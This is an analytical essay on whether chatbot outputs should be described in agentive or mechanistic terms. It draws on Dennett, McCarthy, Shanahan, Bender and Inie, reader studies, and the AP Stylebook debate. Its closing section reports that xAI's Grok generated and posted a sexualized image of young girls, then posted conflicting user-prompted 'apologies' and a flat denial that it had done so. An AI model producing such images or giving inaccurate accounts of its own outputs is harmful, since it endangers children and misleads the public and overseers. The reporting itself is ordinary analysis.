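# Mechanistic and agentive descriptions of chatbot outputs: what is lost when "the model did X" is rewritten

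## How a chatbot produces text, and two ways to describe it

"The chatbot lied to the customer" is an agentive description because it makes an AI system the doer and uses a verb of action or mind. A mechanistic description of the same event explains how the output came about without using verbs of mind. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund, and the reply on the screen reads "We have issued your refund", but nobody at the shop has issued one. A mechanistic rewrite could replace the agentive sentence with "Given the customer's question, the shop's language model assigned a high probability to a false sentence about the refund, and the software displayed it."

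Critics of the agentive wording prefer the rewrite because, they argue, a chatbot generates probable text shaped by training and company decisions, and "lied" suggests much more than that. Defenders reply that people can predict what such systems do next by talking about beliefs and goals, and often can't by using the mechanistic wording. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how the sentence got onto the customer's screen.

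### From probabilities to a reply

A large language model, the core of a chatbot like this one, is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. The function first computes a raw score s for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities:

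p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the operator chooses the temperature, T. In the example below, the refund reply so far is "We have". The scores are invented, T is 1, and the vocabulary has only four tokens, whereas a real one has tens of thousands or more.

| Next token | Raw score | Probability | After training that rewards good news | With a record of the delay in the prompt |
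|---|---|---|---|---|
| issued | 5 | 64% | 83% | 5% |
| approved | 4 | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| delayed | 3 | 9% | 4% | 93% |
| refused | 2 | 3% | 2% | under 1% |

The software now draws one token at random, with the probabilities as weights. If it draws "issued", it adds that token to the text and runs the function again on "We have issued", and so on until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be drawn, and raising it makes them less so. At T = 0.5 the probability of "issued" would rise to about 87%, and at T = 2 it would fall to about 46%. If a thousand customers sent the same question, each would set off a separate run, or instance, of the same model. With the figures in the third column, about 640 customers would read that the shop had issued the refund and about 30 that it had refused. If someone then says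 "the chatbot lied", it is unclear whether the liar is the model or one instance of it.

The scores come from training. Developers start with a network whose parameters are random numbers, feed it text that people have written, and adjust the parameters a little each time so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token was "issued", the penalty is about 0.45 for a model that gave it 64% and about 3.5 for one that gave it 3%. Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes the result as a model of how tokens are distributed in the vast public body of human writing. On his account, giving the model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" amounts to asking which words are likely to come next, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer.

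Developers then train the model further by reward. People or programs rate its outputs, and the developers change the parameters so that highly rated outputs become more likely. Shanahan illustrates this with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. Before this stage, the prompt "Boris Frump is a" might lead equally often to a compliment and to an insult. If the company has asked its raters to favour neutrality, the trained model produces something like "a well-known politician". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some companies have trained their chatbots in this way to deny firmly that they are conscious and others have not, so a chatbot's denial is primarily evidence about a company's choice. In the refund example, raters who liked good news might have pushed the score of "issued" from 5 to 6, which is enough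 to raise its probability from 64% to 83%.

The company that runs a chatbot also writes text that most users never see. Shanahan explains that early systems needed it because a question followed directly by its answer is fairly rare in human writing, while scripts with named speakers are common. Engineers therefore put a short script before the user's question, in which a person asks things and a clever AI answers them. Companies now use this space, called the system prompt, for policy instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps for the chatbot Claude start every conversation with such instructions, and for current models the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

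The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published instructions for two successive versions of Claude. The newer set has a long passage against reproducing lyrics, a request for brevity, and a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The passage on lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. Anyone who reports that "Claude refused to quote the song" has therefore left out a decision that people at Anthropic took. (Willison's own title hands the wanting to the prompt, which shows how easily the idiom comes.)

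The user's message and anything the software has fetched to go with it come after the company's instructions, and they can outweigh every other influence on the output. If the shop's software had put the refund record into the prompt, and the record showed a delay, the score of "delayed" might have risen from 3 to 8 and the false sentence would have become rare, as in the last column of the table.

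So far, the output is text on a screen. In a tool loop it can have other effects, and a language model that runs in such a loop is an AI agent. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software combines the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which it converts into tokens. The model then outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user message can set off hundreds of these rounds, which may change files. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request. Bolin is giving an engineer's account of the machinery, but he describes this moment in agentive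 terms: "From the agent's perspective, its work is complete."

If the shop's chatbot has a tool for paying refunds, "We have issued your refund" might be true because the model's earlier output caused the payment. The same sentence might also follow a failed payment, with the error message a few lines earlier in the prompt. A chatbot with no access to payments could display the same words.

### Three levels of mechanism

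A mechanistic description of the refund reply could explain how the text was generated, what the model computed internally, or how the model was trained and deployed. These are very different explanations, and critics and defenders often have different ones in mind.

An account of text generation in terms of prompts, probabilities and sampling is available for every output and true of all of them, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of output. Shanahan compares the Neil Armstrong prompt with one about Frodo Baggins, which the model completes with "the Shire", and with "Twinkle twinkle", which it completes with "little star". The completions are a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line of a nursery rhyme, but the account of how the model generated them is the same. Shanahan sees this as a reason to be careful with words like "knows". A defender of agentive language can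 use the same observation to argue that if the account is identical for a true reply about a refund and a false one, it can't explain why the customer got the false one.

An account of internal computation describes what happens inside the network between the prompt and the probabilities. The best-known example, covered in a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the state of the board inside the model, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. The alteration matters because, as the review also cautions, a network often contains readable information that plays no part in its output. For the refund, the equivalent finding would be an internal state that encoded "delayed" while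 the reply came out as "issued". That finding would be mechanistic, but it would also be the best support one could hope for that "lied" was roughly accurate.

Training and deployment are things people did before the chatbot answered. The developer may have rewarded cheerful answers, or the shop may have given customers with refund questions a chatbot that couldn't see the refund records. The critics' complaint here is about blame, and they have some evidence for it. Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that framing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influences how people divide responsibility for a harm between the system and its creators.

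Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these levels. Critics who argue that chatbots have no beliefs usually appeal to text generation, while those who argue that "the chatbot lied" excuses the shop appeal to deployment. Defenders of agentive wording who complain that mechanistic wording explains nothing are also mostly thinking of text generation, but when they look for evidence that a model has something like beliefs, they often turn to internal computation.

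### Dennett's chess computer

The choice between descriptions is older than chatbots. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three stances a person might take to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The physical stance involves tracing the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a move. This would work in principle but would be a "pointless and herculean labor", so people keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. The design stance relies on knowing the program and assuming that each part will do its job. The intentional stance involves treating the machine as having certain information and goals, and working out the most reasonable move given both.

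Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was useful to someone playing against a chess computer, because the best programs had by then become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. He acknowledged that predictions from this stance are precarious. They assume that the machine works as its makers intended and that the design is good, so any flaw in the program can make them wrong. He defended the stance because its predictions come true often enough to be worth making. He called the decision to adopt it pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself, and said the same person could use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to redesign it, and the physical stance to repair it.

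Dennett's definition does not require that the computer really have beliefs. He added that one could call what one ascribes to it "Intentional whatnots" and arrive at the same predictions. Replacing "the chatbot believed that the refund had gone out" with "the chatbot had the information that the refund had gone out" therefore removes the mental verb but keeps the intentional stance. Dennett made this point about chess, where the information has to be available to the computer in choosing a move. He compared having information without being able to use it to owning an encyclopaedia in a language one can't read. In his sense, a rewrite leaves the intentional stance only when it no longer relies on working out what would be reasonable given some information and some goal.

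Explanations of how a chatbot generates text belong to the design stance, as does most work on its internal computation. Explanations of its training and deployment do not fit any of the stances very well, because they describe how the system came to be as it is and who deployed it.

### McCarthy's condition

Dennett asked when the intentional stance is useful. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a condition for individual ascriptions: ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys "the same information" about the machine as it would about a human being. The ascription is also useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve it. McCarthy distinguished legitimacy from usefulness because an ascription can be legitimate but of little use.

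To give "the same information" here, an ascription has to narrow down the possibilities. It must distinguish the machine's present state from its states at other times, from the state it would be in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. If one would ascribe a belief to the shop's chatbot no matter what it did, that ascription would fail this test.

McCarthy then took on the hardest case for his view, a program whose complete listing one possesses. One could in principle simulate everything it will do without any notion of belief. He nevertheless gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it:

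1. An observer usually can't see the program's current state directly, and may find what can be learned about it easier to express as beliefs and goals.
2. A simulation might be a billion times too slow, or the facts about the surroundings that it needs may be missing.
3. Beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations would yield.
4. The structure of beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
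5. That structure is probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults.
6. The difference between two programs may come out best as a difference in what they believe.

All six concern the describer's limits. They apply fairly well to language models, since a developer who has all of a model's parameters still can't tell what it will say by reading them. The fifth applies least well, because nobody wrote a language model's parameters with a structure of beliefs in mind.

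In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy says that a thermostat can have just three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He admitted that he included this example partly to provoke. His example of a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users, is more persuasive. When a user complains that the system will not run his job, a technician may suppose that it believes the user has just had a turn, or that it believes his quota has run out. Each guess suggests something different to check, and the technician needs to know little about the code.

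McCarthy also held that one should count a communicating machine's assertions among its beliefs, unless one is ascribing to it a goal that involves lying. By this rule, "the chatbot lied" ascribes to the chatbot both a belief that the refund had not gone out and a goal served by saying that it had. The default reading of a false reply is that the system was wrong. Calling the reply a lie requires other evidence, such as an internal note from the same conversation that correctly lists the refund as delayed.

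He also wanted ascribed beliefs to be reasonably stable, which is a problem with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that deception presupposes beliefs and that the intentional stance is often helpful with language models. But it notes that a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. If a clerk writes "delayed" in the ledger and "issued" to the customer, the contradiction shows that he is deceiving the customer. The same contradiction from a chatbot is much weaker evidence of deception, because the two outputs may come from two prompts that each set up a different belief.

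### Alice, Bob and BOT

Shanahan did not object to the intentional stance itself. People say that a phone thinks they are in the car park or that the mail server won't talk to the network, and he considered this harmless because nobody takes it literally enough to tell the server to try harder. He thought the same language could mislead people about chatbots. Chatbots converse so much like humans, yet work so differently, that people who say "it knows" may start to expect everything else that knowing involves in a human.

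In his comparison, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might reasonably say that they both knew. But Bob understands that a person is asking, has some idea of what she wants, and answers to inform her. If she doubted him, he could look it up, ask someone, or argue the point. BOT adds Alice's question to the end of a script, and its language model produces the answer by continuing that script.

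Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the system that engineers build on it. He argues that it is a category mistake to say the bare model knows where Burundi is. It may "know" that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is knowledge about words, like knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle". The bare model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopaedia does. Saying that the whole system has beliefs is not a category mistake, but he thinks it is false for a system as simple as BOT. Having beliefs about the world requires the ability to revise them in response to evidence from the world, and BOT has no way to seek that evidence.

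Shanahan disagrees with Dennett less than he seems to. He grants that the intentional stance licenses Alice's remark that BOT knew the answer, but he still denies that BOT knows a person is asking. "BOT knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a decent guide to how BOT will answer related questions about the map, whereas "BOT wants Alice to be well informed" doesn't help predict what a program that continues a script will do. An observer can therefore accept the first ascription and reject the second on Dennett's own terms.

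Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says his concern is with when a word is appropriate, and rejects many readers' interpretation of his argument, that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. Instead of "ChatGPT knows you're a computer scientist", he suggests, one could say that "ChatGPT's weights predispose it to emit the string XYZ" on receiving the string ABC. He concedes that the loose version is easier to say and helps in making sense of the conversation that follows. He also arranges systems in a hierarchy, starting with a simple chatbot, which cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water, the kind of situation in which the word "belief" is ordinarily used. The need for caution "gradually lessens" as systems gain access to images and web pages, the ability to run code, and finally a robot's body.

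The hierarchy makes the original argument somewhat dated. The agent in Bolin's account can do something a little like going to look. The software opens the file, the contents enter the prompt, and the next output depends on them. So the case against using "knows" for beliefs about the files on a computer is weaker for Codex in 2026 than it was for BOT in 2022.

Shanahan's worry about misplaced expectations has modest support. In their review, Freire and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" for any attribution of human-like properties to something that isn't human, warranted or not, and point out that even a verb like "says" can suggest an intentional speaker. They report an experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the attribution led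 people to follow the advice. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand as long as the speaker makes their limits clear.

### What to ask of a rewrite

Replacing "the chatbot lied" with "the model assigned a high probability to a false sentence" loses information about what the system would do in other circumstances. "Lied" suggests that a customer who asked for a payment reference might get an invented one, and that the same system, given the same record, would report the delay correctly to the shop's staff. The replacement suggests neither. Experiments can test such predictions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded prompts to models about each of several hundred cases, inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others. This worked well for highly capable models and poorly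 for weaker ones, so dropping "believes" loses more predictive information for some systems than for others. "Lied" also ascribes a goal to the system, and researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness.

McCarthy's requirement that an ascription distinguish one state from another applies to rewrites as well. The customer could have received the same false sentence because the refund record never reached the prompt, because a payment failed and the reply did not reflect the error, or because the shop had instructed the model to keep customers calm. An account that mentions only probable text fits all three cases equally well. Adding the missing record, the error or the instruction would distinguish them, and the account would be just as mechanistic.

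Rewriting an agentive sentence can make it harder to tell who did what. The agentive sentence names a culprit, though possibly the wrong one, since it leaves out the shop and the developer. Many rewrites are worse because they name nobody, as in "the output contained an inaccurate statement about a refund". Describing the training and deployment brings the people back into the account, provided that someone has found out what they did.

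The original may also have implied something false. "Lied" implies that the system in some sense took the refund to be still outstanding, and that it produced the sentence to make the customer think otherwise. McCarthy's test for a deliberate action, whether the output would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different, is relevant to the second implication. Shanahan later described chatbot output as role play, text in keeping with a character that training and the prompt have set up. On that account, "lied" could be true of the character and false of the system. But if the refund record never reached the prompt, and nothing else in the prompt showed that the money was still owed, "lied" is the wrong verb whatever one thinks about the minds of machines.

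## A proposed list of replacement words for describing AI

Some critics would reject "lied" even if the refund record had been in the prompt. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that the verb overstates what happened because it implies an ability to understand communication and a choice to communicate in a certain way. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie studies generative AI and human thinking at the IT University of Copenhagen. They also object to milder words. On their account, a chatbot doesn't answer questions or make mistakes, and it can't "ignore" an instruction because only something capable of paying attention can ignore anything. In June 2026 they published a list of replacements, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, which is among the most explicit proposals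 for rewriting agentive sentences.

Overselling is one of Bender and Inie's three main reasons for avoiding agentive wording. They think a system isn't intelligent just because it flawlessly carries out a task that takes intelligence in a person. They also argue that agentive wording hides the people who build and use these systems. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* likewise argues that the wording can lead people to treat software as an independent decision-maker, when institutions built it and chose where to use it. Finally, Bender and Inie hold that the wording makes people trust and rely on chatbots too much. For example, someone impressed by a chatbot's prose may then take its health advice.

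### The eight categories

The list draws on a *First Monday* study by Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender, who sorted anthropomorphic language into eight categories. Glessmer (2026) summarises the study in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. The table combines her examples with those on the June list.

| Category | Wording they object to | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
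| Thinking, and the products of thinking (two categories) | speech recognition; goal; hallucination; the model shows bias | automatic transcription; success condition; undesirable output; the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles to do something | none |
| Communication | answer; chatbot | output; conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students; AI agent | the students used ChatGPT; probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
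| Human roles | tutor; co-creator | a name for what the tool does |
| Names and pronouns | Claude; who's right? | Anthropic's conversation simulator; is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphors | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Bender and Inie propose "probabilistic automation" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", though they would rather people named the particular product or function. They offer no replacements for emotion words because they think there is no accurate way to describe the feelings of something that has none. They admit that some of their phrases are clunky but see an advantage in that, because a writer who has to use a longer phrase may stop to think about what the software does.

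Some entries are clear improvements. "Automatic transcription" is better than "speech recognition" because it names a product that anyone can check against the recording, rather than an ability with no obvious test. Others fail by Bender and Inie's own standard. "Data is used in setting model weights" leaves out whoever at the company picked the data and ran the training, just as "the model consumes data" did.

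### McDermott's "wishful mnemonics"

Bender and Inie trace their worry to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who made fun of his own field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers name the parts of a program as reminders of what they are for. McDermott complained that AI researchers chose names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which described what they hoped the code would do, and he called these names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine, he admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later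 used the phrase to name one of several fallacies in how people think about AI.

McDermott's remedy is stricter than the 2026 list because "G0034" is a blank label, so researchers can persuade readers only with evidence about what the code does. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" already characterises the program. His remedy is also more lenient, because he held the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", which leaves open that some program might deserve the name. (John McCarthy's condition for ascribing beliefs, published three years later, is one account of how it might.) Bender and Inie have already decided, and no behaviour by a chatbot would change their minds.

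The comparison is also loose, because McDermott was writing about names that programmers chose before their programs did much. Most people who say that a chatbot understood them are describing a reply they have read, and nobody had named a part of the language model "UNDERSTAND". His complaint applies better to techniques that developers name in advance, such as "chain of thought", the usual term for the text a model writes before its answer. Bender and Inie also give this example.

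### Five sentences rewritten

The proposal works best where the system is the subject of a sentence only out of habit. Bender and Inie give the example "AI systems need more and more power every year". One could follow their advice to put people back in and write "Technology companies use more electricity every year to train and run language models". The rewrite loses nothing, since nobody predicts electricity demand from what a model wants. It also prompts readers to ask which companies these are and whether they have to use so much.

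"ChatGPT assisted students with their essays" becomes "The students used ChatGPT for their essays". This is better if nobody has measured the result, because "assisted" implies that the students were better off. If a trial has shown that they were, the writer can add "and got higher marks", which is more exact than "assisted".

"The AI agent booked the wrong flight" is harder to rewrite. Replacing the noun gives "The probabilistic, unverified software manipulator booked the wrong flight". The software is still the subject of "booked", and "manipulator" sounds, if anything, more scheming than "agent". "Unverified" would also be false of a tested product. Bender and Inie chose the phrase partly for its ugly acronym, and they invite better suggestions.

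Their other advice for this category is to make a person the doer, as in "The employee used the software to book the wrong flight." Suppose one employee asked for Tuesday by mistake and got a Tuesday ticket, while another asked for Thursday and also got a Tuesday ticket. The sentence fits both events, but it wrongly implies that the second employee was at fault. "The agent booked Tuesday although she had asked for Thursday" distinguishes the two events. So does "She entered Thursday, and the model's output requested a Tuesday ticket", which has no verb of mind and still identifies the software as the source of the error. The problem is the rule that people should be the doers, which a mechanistic description doesn't need.

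The list replaces "goal" with "success condition" in sentences such as "The chatbot's goal was to end the conversation". If the shop counted a conversation as a success whenever the customer left without complaining, "The shop's success condition was that the customer left without complaining" is better because it reports a decision that people made. But "goal" has another use, the one Dennett had in mind. Suppose the developers rewarded customer satisfaction, and nearly all the satisfied customers in training had received a voucher. The finished chatbot offers everyone vouchers and keeps returning to them when a customer wants a repair, even though that customer leaves annoyed. Nobody made vouchers the success condition. A second chatbot, trained for the same satisfaction scores, arranges repairs. Both have the same success condition, so a writer limited to that term can't describe the difference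 between them that a customer would most want to know.

The last sentence is "The chatbot hallucinated a refund". Complaints about the verb are common, and in August 2026 someone asked the Associated Press to ban it, as PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported. With the list's replacements, the sentence would become something like "The conversation simulator produced an undesirable output about a refund". That would also describe an insult, or a true but unwelcome statement that the shop had refused the refund. A shop that mainly wants calm customers might even find the false confirmation desirable. Brookings complains that "hallucination" already lumps together problems as different as missing source material, unclear prompts and tampered training data, and "undesirable output" covers even more.

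Bender and Inie reply that desirable and undesirable outputs differ only for the people who interpret them, because the system produces all its text in the same way. This is true of text generation but may not be true of internal computation, and the choice of vocabulary shouldn't settle that question in advance. The sentence "With no refund record in the prompt, the model produced a false statement that the shop had paid" avoids mental verbs and keeps the facts an engineer would need.

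### Effects on readers

Two years before the list appeared, Inie, Druga, Bender and a fourth co-author tested whether agentive wording makes people trust a product more. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), they recruited 954 people online and showed them eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. They wrote two pitches of under 80 words for each product, one full of anthropomorphic language and one without it. For each pair, every participant saw one product pitched in the first style and the other in the second, assigned at random. The researchers then asked participants which product they would trust more for themselves, which they thought would give its users better output, or both.

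Participants chose the anthropomorphic pitches about half the time, as we would expect if the wording made no difference. They did so in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust (51.0%) and 2,529 of 4,968 about output (50.9%). With that many choices, the margin of error is roughly 1.4 percentage points, so an average effect of more than two or three points is unlikely.

Preferences varied somewhat around this average. In the first of the experiment's two studies, people preferred the anthropomorphic pitch 57% of the time for recommender systems and 56% for personal assistants, but only 43% for drones. The researchers then changed the kind of anthropomorphic language used for each product. The preference for assistants stayed at 56%, but the result for drones disappeared. Across both studies and both questions, 5 of the 32 comparisons between pairs were statistically significant, and chance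 alone would produce one or two. The kind of product may therefore matter, but the evidence is weak.

A few participants misunderstood the plainer pitches. One trusted an email assistant "more than any AI" after reading that it used "automatic pattern matching", the researchers' substitute for "artificial intelligence". Another favoured a legal product because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but the pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks". Inie and colleagues call this a significant risk. The rewording had the opposite of its intended effect on these readers, because it left them with a false belief that the familiar term would have prevented.

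The experiment can't rule out effects of hearing such language for years, and the participants never saw any output. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tried a stronger treatment. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three stances. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools for various tasks, and the third as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

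People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The averages were 5.00 and 4.47 for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning, and 2.15 and 1.62 for emotional ones. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, did not differ. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and it appeared again in a new sample of 604 people nine months later. The shift in belief is real but limited, because even the companion group rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

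Trust showed the opposite pattern. On the same kind of scale, people who had seen the tool video rated their trust in the outputs at 4.77, compared with 4.31 for people who had seen the companion video. Bender and Inie recommend describing these systems as tools, but in this study that description was associated with more trust.

Chen and colleagues also measured reliance in their second sample. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of responses from an invented system called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, with no significant difference between the videos. When Theta's response contradicted itself, however, people who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. That supports explaining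 how the systems work, which involves more than swapping words, since the video spent several minutes on it.

Misplaced trust, then, has the least support of Bender and Inie's three reasons. The evidence on overselling is better. Their essay cites research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with higher competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models", and the companion video led people to attribute more to a language model's mind.

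### Effects on research

McDermott thought researchers were the likeliest victims of their own vocabulary. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common that vocabulary has become. They used an automatic score that Cheng had developed with other colleagues. The procedure hides the word for the system in a sentence, so that "The model understands" becomes "[blank] understands", and an older language model estimates which pronoun belongs in the gap:

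A = ln( p(he or she) / p(it) )

A score above zero means that a human pronoun is the likelier fit. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence in it scored above zero. Among 158,847 abstracts of computer science preprints, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about language models it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate archive of 41,836 abstracts on language technology, it went from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. (The levels for preprints are less certain than the rise, because the axis of the paper's own chart stops at 30%.)

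The score measures wording, regardless of what the writer believes, so a paper that argued against anthropomorphism could easily count as anthropomorphic. Lecture slides from Stanford University give the example of a sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think" and tend to make things up. That sentence scores 1.9, which means that, by the procedure's estimate, a human pronoun was nearly seven times as likely as "it".

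Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind the words and discuss five: that human-like methods are the best way to train a model, that a safe model must reason about human values, that tests made for people are good tests of models, that human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgments about intention, and that using a chatbot should resemble talking to a person. They argue that each has kept researchers from considering alternatives. For example, developers who think of excessive agreement with users as servility may try to fix it with prompts about independence and self-assertion, as one might encourage a timid employee, when the cause could be the training.

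Ibrahim and Cheng's most concrete case is chain of thought. People work through hard problems in words, so developers had models do the same. Hao and colleagues then tried feeding the network's internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. Ibrahim and Cheng present this as an approach that the human analogy had obscured. Yet Hao and colleagues called their paper *Training large language models to reason in a continuous latent space*. They dropped the assumption that reasoning needs words but kept the verb "reason", so the verb can't have been what obscured the approach. The count shows how often researchers write like this, and the five cases show that alternatives exist, but neither shows that the wording delayed anyone.

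Ibrahim and Cheng credit anthropomorphic thinking with real advances, including chain-of-thought prompting. They don't want to abolish it, and their call for "a both-and, rather than an either-or approach" is very different from a list of words to avoid.

### The Associated Press Stylebook

On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press, a news agency whose style guide many journalists follow, posted a reminder on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told writers to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics. Landymore's *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (2026) collected the angry replies, three of them from people who work for AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should be making "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review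 had described the fictional robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and said that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the statement was false. He wrote that AI systems clearly think, and that a definition of thinking is bad if it excludes something able to solve a famous mathematical problem.

The reminder joins a claim about machines to advice for writers, and the objections apply to different parts of it. An editor could accept Rozenshtein's point, drop the claim and keep the advice. Shevlin's point counts against the advice, but it is stronger for film robots than for chatbots, because people may ask a chatbot about a refund, while no reader of the review will seek such help from Optimus Prime. Ball's example bears on "think" and perhaps on "understand", but not on "feel", and only a little on "want". The AP put four verbs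 into one sentence although the evidence for each is different, and Ball's reply also treats them too much alike if it is read as a defence of anthropomorphic language in general.

Some supporters of the guidance fear that human terms flatter the product, but Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece of November 2026, that they can exaggerate the threat. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli makes fun of the dramatic verbs by applying them to a child in her family who had worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. She writes that the child had not "escaped containment" and was just good at spotting patterns and highly motivated. The joke works against "go rogue" but not against "want" or "understand", because the child certainly wanted to get online and understood how the password was made up.

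Navaroli also reports that the AP would like journalists to explain instead what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. This advice has drawn much less attention than the four verbs. A reporter who followed it in the refund case would have to find out whether the chatbot had access to the shop's records, how often it gave false confirmations, and which company had set it up that way. The article would then contain most of what a reader needs, even if an editor left "lied" in the headline.

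## "Grok apologised": text written at a user's request

In January 2026, many news outlets reported that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had apologised. Almost nine months later, the Associated Press told writers that AI systems do not feel. xAI also owns the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply from Grok's own account. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing images, as DW reported, and users began telling Grok to undress women in photographs. On 28 December, one user asked for an image of two young girls in underwear, and Grok generated and posted it.

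### What the users asked for

The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) gives the clearest order of events. On 30 December a user asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and then asked about the legal consequences of such an image. Grok replied with a list of American penalties. The user next asked for a "heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened. The note Grok posted began "Dear Community", expressed deep regret, put the girls' ages at 12 to 16, called the image a failure in safeguards, and ended by saying that xAI was reviewing the matter.

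Other users made different requests in the replies. One asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces the reply. This note has the same salutation, but it calls the image "just pixels", tells anyone upset to log off, and states that xAI is revolutionising technology, "not babysitting sensitivities". Another user asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*, and received a note beginning "Meesa so sorry, community!"

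Some of Grok's replies that week followed more neutral messages. When a user asked on 1 January whether it had generated such pictures of minors, the reply was that there had been "isolated cases". When a user reported more images the next day, Grok's reply included the sentence "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Another user that Friday got a reply flatly denying that Grok had generated any images of children in bikinis, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*.

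### What xAI had stated

Reporters who asked xAI for comment received an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies", but X made a statement that weekend. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that X promised to remove illegal material and suspend the accounts responsible, and that it repeated Musk's warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it. The statement contained no apology or admission that the safeguards had failed.

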